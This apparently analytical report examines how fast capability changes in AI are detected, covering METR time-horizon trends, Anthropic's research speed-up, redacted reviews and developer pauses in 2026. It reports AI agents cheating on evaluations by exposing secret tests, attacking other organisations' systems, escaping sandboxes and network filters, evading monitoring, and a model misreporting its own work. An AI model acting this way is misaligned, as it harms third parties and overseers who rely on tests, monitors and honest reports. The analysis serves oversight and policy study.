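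Better tests shorten the delay more than tolerating extra false alarms does. Doubling the information gathered each month halves the delay, whereas accepting one false alarm every five years instead of one a decade saves only about 1.4 months. How many false alarms a government should accept also depends on what it does when the alarm goes off. One a year does little harm if the government only orders more tests, but would soon discredit the alarm if each one halted training across an industry.

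The formula probably underestimates how long it takes to detect a change in AI progress. It assumes that results shift abruptly and that every month after the shift is equally informative, but when growth speeds up, results barely differ from the old trend at first. If a horizon that was doubling every seven months starts doubling every four, it will be only 25% above the old trend after three months, and 2.4 times as high as the old trend after a year.

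### How long the growth estimates took to change

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, noting that growth might have been faster from 2024. The following January, METR (2026) published a larger set of tasks, with 228 instead of 170, including 31 that took people eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, or nearly six and a half months, but recent models had improved much faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new figures, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. Other estimates made in 2026 put the doubling time at about four months.

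If progress sped up at the start of 2024, METR suspected it after a little over a year and took about two years to publish an estimate that clearly showed it. Part of that delay came from fitting one line to every model since 2019. Such a line includes years of slower growth, so it changes little when growth speeds up. To notice an acceleration, a tester has to look at recent models separately, which leaves fewer data points and more noise.

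Anyone who planned with the old figure in the meantime could have been badly wrong. The best model METR had measured by early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, just over eight doublings short of Bova's 291-hour threshold. Models would cross that threshold in late 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, as he assumed, but in late 2027 if each takes four. This two-year gap would be wider in a longer forecast.

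AISI also shortened its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks, from eight months to 4.7, and newer models then exceeded both trends. AISI and METR use different tasks, so a quirk of one set is unlikely to explain both revisions. But they test many of the same models, and if either used too small a computing budget for the newest ones, even its revised estimate would understate the pace of progress.

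A reanalysis of METR's data supports the faster trend more than it supports the individual time horizons. METR averages the times of the people who complete a task and treats the result as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for the uncertainty in those times, for people's failed attempts, and for tasks where nobody succeeded and METR had to estimate a time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

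An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate. But it matters to a developer who has promised new safeguards at a particular horizon, because a factor of 2.3 is nearly five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR's data are therefore better for showing that progress has accelerated than for showing the month in which a model crossed a threshold. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error that could also affect the growth rate. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy tasks. Only METR has the data to check this.

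### When models outgrow the test

To place a model on its scale, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, twice the estimate for the leading model two months earlier. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the range of uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. METR staff gave similar warnings, and one of them, David Rein, wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

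About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so developers could in principle have trained on them. Leaving these tasks out makes little difference to most models' estimated time horizons, but it reduces Opus 4.6's by 40%, mainly because the model did so well on a public set of research engineering problems.

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55. That range spans about 11 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. If the doubling time had recently dropped from seven months to four, testers with only this measurement couldn't have ruled out the old trend until the faster growth had lasted more than eight months. Before then, the old trend would still have predicted a horizon within the range.

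The same thing has happened to a more specialised test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. This ability matters because people can't read how the model reached its answer. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Only months later, Astra came close to solving the whole test. This showed that the forecast had been far too slow, but the researchers could only estimate that Astra's horizon was between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

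Models have also become better at cheating on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on which cheating attempts METR noticed and how it counted them.

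METR says that its capacity is limited, so it may measure a new model only some time after release, or not at all. When it does test a model before release, it may have little time. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access and used five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It called the work preliminary. An evaluation this short can inform a decision on one release, but detecting a change in the growth rate takes results from several models.

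### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results for publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, focus on abilities that could speed up AI research and that, according to the rest of the title, "are getting harder to measure". To address the shortage of hard tasks, they used some new ones that would take people far longer than anything in the earlier set, and others that are more open-ended and require judgement.

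On the long tasks, growth has continued at about the same pace. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning came to use a sizeable share of developers' computing power. There was no sign of a slowdown by November. If a working week is 40 hours and the pace holds, models will pass Bova's 291-hour threshold in the summer of 2027, more than two years earlier than his seven-month trend implies.

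Models did less well on the judgement tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. METR also asked models to rate philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

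Models also improved on these tasks. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. None of the designs was useful to METR's staff, so the bar was presumably lower than that.

One explanation for the gap is how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. If this explanation is right, the time horizon could keep doubling while models' ability to decide what is worth doing improves more slowly.

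The update solves the shortage of hard tasks for now but brings other difficulties. Hardly anyone can afford to pay several people to spend weeks on each task, so testers increasingly have to estimate how long the longest ones would take. ErnestScribbler's analysis shows how much the horizons depend on those times. The results for judgement rest on the opinions of METR's own researchers, who know better than most what a useful test looks like but may disagree with one another. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

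Two grades a year apart show that models are improving but don't give a growth rate, which is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to see automated AI research coming. If results on judgement tasks supplied only 0.1 units of information a month, a tester who tolerated one false alarm a year would need about 25 months to confirm a change. People might therefore recognise a rapid improvement in research judgement last, although it could matter more than any other. Tests of public models also leave out whatever developers use internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to cover internal use at one company.

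### How sceptics read the measurements

Some critics doubt that the time horizon measures anything important, even if it is measured precisely. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived. A computer can mark all of them, none involves working or competing with other agents, and few limit resources or penalise mistakes. METR itself had listed these differences from real work. Witkin also complains that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons far more than their growth rate, but no reanalysis of the same tasks can show whether progress on them carries over to ordinary work.

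In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the alarm over the result for Mythos Preview in May. He stresses that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that Mythos was not far off the existing trend on a broader index of capabilities. He also denies that Mythos had outgrown METR's tasks, because it still had plenty of room to improve at an 80% or 95% success rate. He is right that a stricter standard keeps a test usable for longer. At 80%, the horizon of Mythos was only about four hours. But METR's own check found that a different choice of curve could double the 80% horizon, so using the stricter standard also adds uncertainty.

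Naam's case relies on work inside AI companies. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, METR's scale predicts task lengths 33 times longer than models actually manage at OpenAI and 41 times longer than they manage at Google. Some of that gap was expected, because METR times programmers with general skills, and a specialist in the particular area might finish up to ten times faster. If the ratio stayed at 33 and the length of tasks models can complete doubled every four months, models would reach a given length in real work about 20 months after reaching it on the benchmark, so the benchmark would give early warning. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the benchmark is becoming a worse guide to real work.

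OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. Success also varied with the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

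A rough calculation using the kind of S-curve METR uses converts the four success rates into time horizons. The length of task that OpenAI's agents completed half the time grew by a factor of about 2.6 in those seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The length they completed 80% of the time grew by only about 30%, to roughly 16 minutes, which is also Naam's figure. The agents had become much better at occasionally finishing long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. The 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong by a large factor. OpenAI's researchers may also have given their agents different kinds of work in October than in March.

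Whether a change registers can therefore depend on which success rate people track. A company that wants an agent to do its accounts needs one that almost never fails, and by that standard little had changed by October. A criminal who can try the same attack a hundred times needs it to work only once, so the 50% horizon is, if anything, too strict a measure of that danger. A government that followed only the 80% figures would have had a fair picture of how soon firms could rely on agents for research work, but would have noticed late what someone willing to tolerate many failures could already do with them.

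## How long developers' knowledge takes to reach outsiders

Kinniment and colleagues based METR's November update on public models. By the time a company releases a model, its staff may have been using it for months, sometimes to help build the next one. A government that relies on published tests is therefore judging older models than the ones developers are using.

The best-documented case of this delay is the speed-up of AI research at Anthropic in 2026. METR reviewed the company's claims in May, Anthropic then published its own estimates, and METR examined the company's internal data in the autumn. Readers can therefore compare what insiders believed at a given date with what the public had heard.

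### The February report and METR's review

Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are. In its February 2026 report, it argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

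Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it covered too few people, offered coarse answer options and framed its questions badly. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more when there are few answers. METR's broader objection was that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. By the autumn, METR thought this speed-up was happening.

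Readers could not have checked most of Anthropic's argument themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence that Anthropic had used but not published, including its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that were not in the report. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 could not do the necessary research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields since its release. That second kind of evidence takes months to build up, so someone reading the report when it came out would have had to trust Anthropic or wait.

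### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic announced that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from public figures that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher.

Such a calculation depends on coding's share of the work. In one simple economic model, someone who produces eight times as much code produces 8^*s* times as much overall, where *s* is that share. Overall output doubles if the share is a third and is 2.8 times as high if it is a half. Kwa also had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He noted that the conclusion was his own and that others at METR disagreed. Even if he was right, models would not necessarily improve twice as fast, because a researcher with twice as many ideas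 ready to test may still have to wait for computers.

Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document, on 14 August. The company rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best tests of research tasks had saturated (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The report covered events only up to 15 July, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thinks a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but had become quite long.

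Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported on the day of publication that Anthropic believed AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

Anthropic had also written a private version, which METR later read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, the central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

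The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to a factor of two and how unsure the company was. A government would have needed both facts. Officials who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have put the subject aside until the next report, but learning that the company might already have passed two would have given them a reason to ask questions in August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

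### How METR measured the speed-up

Published estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September, put it at 1.5 times or more but did not claim a doubling. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7. On 5 November METR published an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

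METR spent 11 weeks on the work. According to a list that thezvi quotes, it received material including test scores for internal models, training efficiency records, figures for computing power and staff numbers, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and refused a few. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to accept Anthropic's scores and could not check how well the company had brought out the models' abilities.

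The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the company's models had gained points before and after October 2025:

*speed-up* = *points gained per year since October 2025* / *points gained per year before*

A result of 1.9 means that a year of recent progress equalled almost two years at the earlier pace. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in a year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

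METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because, as Infobae reports, METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR could place an unreleased model on the same timeline as the others by using the date when most staff gained access to it.

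An example with assumed numbers shows why unreleased models matter so much. Suppose a company's best score rises by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points a year after that, and the company releases each model four months after its staff start using it. In the year to October 2026, staff see a rise of 19 points. Customers see four months of progress at the old pace and eight at the new one, a rise of 16 points. Staff would therefore estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, while customers would estimate 1.6.

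Now suppose the company becomes more cautious during the year and extends the wait before release from four months to eight. Customers see a rise of less than 10 points and conclude that nothing has changed. Elon Musk's suggestion of withholding new capabilities from the public would have this effect, because anyone judging the pace from released models would see a slowdown that had not happened.

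The estimate of 1.9 also depends on choices that the confidence interval does not cover, since the interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives results for some alternative choices. The last column of this table converts each figure into the time it would take to make the progress that took a year at the earlier pace.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Time for 12 months of earlier progress |
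|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, with unreleased models | 1.9 | 6.3 months |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models | about 1.7 | 7.1 months |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 | 8.6 months |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 10.9 to 4.1 months |

If a dangerous capability had been a year away at the old pace, a government that needs eight months to recognise it and respond would act just in time if progress were 1.4 times as fast. At 1.9 times the old pace, it would be almost two months late.

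The lower figure has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals before October 2025 and then caught up, in which case part of its gain would not appear across the industry. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier growth might have been unusually slow. Alternatively, rivals may also have had better models in internal use. METR's 11 weeks of access covered only Anthropic, so leaving out rivals' internal models would make the industry's progress look slower than it was, just as public data understated Anthropic's.

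METR warned that its index might overstate improvement in real work because it covers only well-defined tasks. It also said the estimate could soon prove too low, because automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Outsiders had been unable to settle this.

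Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed several possible causes for Claude Mythos Preview's high scores: a fluke, Anthropic catching up after lagging behind, or Anthropic using an unusually large amount of computing power. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much larger model. METR could rule out computing power as the explanation for the wider trend because it had Anthropic's own figures.

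Deciding how much AI had contributed was harder. METR's estimate that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October was subjective, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight. People voted quickly, with emoji, and staff who feel 12 times as productive may still have to wait for training runs to finish, so their research may not speed up by as much.

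These disagreements show that people can work inside a company without knowing how fast it is progressing. Anthropic's staff had months of experience with the models but still needed an index, a list of dates and a statistical fit to estimate the pace.

### A threshold that Anthropic may have passed

Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated R&D. METR describes the danger as AI speeding up AI development so much that extreme capabilities arrive suddenly. Anthropic's August report used a doubling of research speed as its standard.

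METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that on her reading of METR's other report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

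If METR is right about July, outsiders learned of a possible crossing at least 113 days after it happened. A time horizon that doubles every four months would nearly double in that time. Anthropic's reporting schedule accounts for the first 30 days, up to the August report, which told the public something about the speed-up. The other 83 days passed before METR published a different reading of the evidence, and more frequent reports with the same wording would not have removed that part of the delay.

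Whether the company had crossed a threshold of two depends on the comparison used. Anthropic's August statement compared research with AI to research without it, whereas METR's 1.9 compares recent progress with past progress. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without it would run at about 1.2 times the earlier pace, and AI would be multiplying that pace by about 1.6. On the same evidence, a company would be close to a doubling by METR's comparison but well short of one by Anthropic's. This arithmetic treats METR's rough guess as exact and ignores the help that researchers already had from AI before October 2025, but it shows that outsiders need a threshold's formula as well as its number to tell when a company has passed it.

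### What forecasters had expected

The result surprised people who follow AI closely. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because research tends to have diminishing returns and depends on computing power, which AI assistants can't quickly increase. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. The low end of METR's confidence interval is above that range, though some figures from the alternative analyses fall within it.

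thezvi himself was not surprised, and thought that AI companies had been saying much the same for months. He puts the result several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's own data on how much research its models lead, expects Claude to be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027.

Secrecy explains only part of the delay. Anthropic published its code figures in June, Kwa drew a conclusion from them in July, and Amodei said in September that progress was drastically faster. Many outsiders discounted these claims, with some reason, because the company gains from looking successful and the code figures could be interpreted in other ways. METR's report changed minds because a group that had expected the opposite reached a similar conclusion after seeing the internal data.

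### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company cut most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on what was missing. Some removals were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. METR said much of the missing evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers with the full report might have disagreed with METR.

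Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the danger worse.

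This argument is serious, because if Anthropic had found a better way to use AI in research, a full account could help every rival copy it. But it is a much weaker reason to withhold the account from a government than from the public. An official who has to decide on a rule could read the full report in confidence, as METR did. thezvi suggests that Congress demand to see it and, if necessary, subpoena the company. The argument is also weaker for some kinds of evidence. A description of a training method could help a rival, but the date on which staff started using a model, or its score on a common index, would reveal much less and still let outsiders follow the pace of progress.

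McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood relative to its policy. The analysis would help outsiders most if it included those dates and scores and specified which comparison Anthropic uses for its threshold. Without these details, readers could compare Anthropic's conclusion with METR's but would have little more evidence for either.

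METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its assessments, though they give it free access to their models. Its independence is therefore better protected than a paid auditor's, but it still needs a company's goodwill to get access again.

### What testers can do with the access they get

METR worked with Anthropic on different terms in 2026, and what it could learn varied with those terms. It could form only a preliminary view in its ten business days with Opus 5.5, while the 11-week assessment let it compare many models over several years. For a third project, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto that review or cut parts of it, but cut nothing.

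If reviewers see little secret material, the company has little to remove from their review. This could explain why the October review was uncensored and the November one was heavily cut. A review without redactions may therefore rest on less evidence than one with many, so the number of redactions is a poor guide to how much a reader should trust a review.

Ten business days is short compared with the about two months users took to find that GPT-3 could solve problems step by step. Short access suits questions a tester has already prepared, such as whether a new model beats the last one on a fixed set of tasks. It leaves little time to try new prompts, build tools or look into a strange result.

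Longer access also gives the evidence more time to become outdated while reviewers work on it. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026 on 19 May, seven weeks after the period ended. Anthropic finished training at least one more model during the 11 weeks METR worked there. A standing arrangement, such as the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, would avoid some of this delay because reviewers would not have to start again each time.

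### How long companies took to notice and report incidents

Several companies had to disclose in 2026 that their AI agents had attacked or probed other people's systems. These cases involve delays in noticing what a system did, which are easier to date than delays in noticing what it can do, because an attack happens on a particular day. The dates below come from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, the Associated Press's reporting on government websites, and Anadolu Agency's report on Anthropic.

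| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations, during tests | from April | by 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents and US government websites | summer | by 25 September | by 25 September |

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing the attack to its own agents, so nearly all the delay was in discovering that it was responsible. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made that discovery. In Anthropic's case, at least three months passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure.

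Developers can also be slow to notice faults in their own safeguards. According to rud.is, Anthropic revealed in its August report that for 11 months it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. It then had to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An outside reviewer who read only the company's reports during those months would have missed the gap too, and would have needed permission to test the classifiers directly to find it.

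## Whether recognition changes decisions

A developer can accept that its model has a dangerous or useful ability and still carry on as before. AI companies changed course several times in 2026, sometimes within hours, though most changes lasted only weeks. Anthropic also dropped a promise to pause before any situation had required it to do so. Governments moved more slowly and left most of the decisions to the companies.

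### Anthropic keeps Mythos from the public

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026) reports the company's reason, which was that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to *Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Build Fast with AI. Anthropic gave about 50 vetted organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

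Anthropic decided to restrict Claude Mythos Preview because of what it had seen while using the model itself, before any customer had. It announced the model and the restriction together, so outsiders saw no delay between the two. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the model's 244-page system card was the first the company had published for a model it was not selling.

Anthropic released a similar model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, only 63 days later. mythos.one, an unofficial guide, describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which remains restricted. Unlike Mythos, Fable passes risky requests about hacking or biology to an older, weaker model. Anthropic kept this division when it updated both models in September.

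The Glasswing partners therefore had nine weeks before a comparable model went on general sale. If the filters worked, they had longer before criminals could use one freely. But if open models stayed four to seven months behind the best closed ones, that longer head start ran out between August and November. Large technology companies can repair a lot of software in that time, but a hospital that depends on old equipment may not be able to install the repairs.

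Restricting customers also did not prevent the models from taking unauthorised actions during testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, most by Mythos 5. Preventing such actions required changes to the developers' own work.

### OpenAI stops training twice

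On 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, it shut down a service that ran the isolated environments used in training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could resume.

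OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release for two weeks, though Fortune (2026) reported in mid-August that smaller-scale training and testing were continuing. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, 39 days after discovering what its agents had done.

An incident had prompted this pause, but less than three weeks later a test result led to further restrictions. OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra and restricted work on the model within a day. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model with High capability, and also during development for one with Critical capability. Once Critical was a possibility, delaying the launch was no longer enough, and OpenAI had to restrict its own staff.

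It is hard to know how much the written rule contributed, because OpenAI was already alarmed by the Hugging Face attack and had begun tightening its controls. A company that had suffered no such attack might have found reasons to doubt the test result.

OpenAI also decided in advance when staff should pause an activity, which should shorten later response times. Its new monitoring system alerts staff when a model seems to have crossed an important security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to show first that the activity is dangerous, as they ordinarily would. The rule still depends on the monitoring system detecting the problem.

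OpenAI reported improvements in Astra after this work. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and placed tempting security systems within the models' reach. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol.

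OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model that behaves well in one setting may not in another. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent on a different kind of task was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a fault in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", OpenAI wrote in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

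OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. It decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. According to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

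Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, evidently counting from the day of the incident. The wider pause became public on 25 September, six days before training resumed. During the pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

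OpenAI set the conditions for restarting training and judged whether it had met them. The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had checked the fixes.

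OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a third interruption in the summer, which came from staff use rather than from a formal test or an attack on another company. OpenAI had let some staff use a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the tests before its internal release had missed, so the company suspended access and used the failures to design new tests.

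### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model fell short on safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI explained that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

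This decision followed a test, but the earlier attack on Hugging Face probably influenced it too. OpenAI had raised its alignment standards after that attack, and an agent that exceeds its authority looks more dangerous to a company whose agents have recently broken into someone else's systems. OpenAI might have treated the same test results as ordinary defects a year earlier.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the cancelled model, on 17 November, 50 days after the press reported the cancellation. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says that it was the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, and that it was also rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI considered it more capable of speeding up AI research than any model it had released before, and responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters.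 Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's initial public offering, amid fierce competition for business customers.

| Decision in 2026 | Prompted by | Time from recognition to first change | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Tests | Restricted from the day of announcement | Filtered successor on general sale after 63 days |
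| OpenAI stops some training in July | Incident | Same day | Largest run restarted after 39 days |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra | Tests | Within a day | Released after 27 days, with limits on cyber use |
| OpenAI stops training in September | Incident | Up to five days for the wider pause | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests | Unknown | Successor released after 50 days |

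Developers responded to the test results mainly by changing who could use a model or when it came out, and to the incidents by stopping training. Astra is a partial exception, because the test result also halted some internal work. The developers responded quickly in every case that can be dated, and they relaxed the main restriction within about nine weeks. Nine weeks may be long enough to repair a known fault, but it is too short for a government that needs eight months to recognise a capability and bring in a rule.

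### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy six weeks before it announced Mythos. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause if the company's safeguards were not ready in time. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

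Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. According to the company, the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and a careful developer that fell behind would lose its chance to study the most capable models. Anthropic replaced the pledge with published safety goals and regular risk reports.

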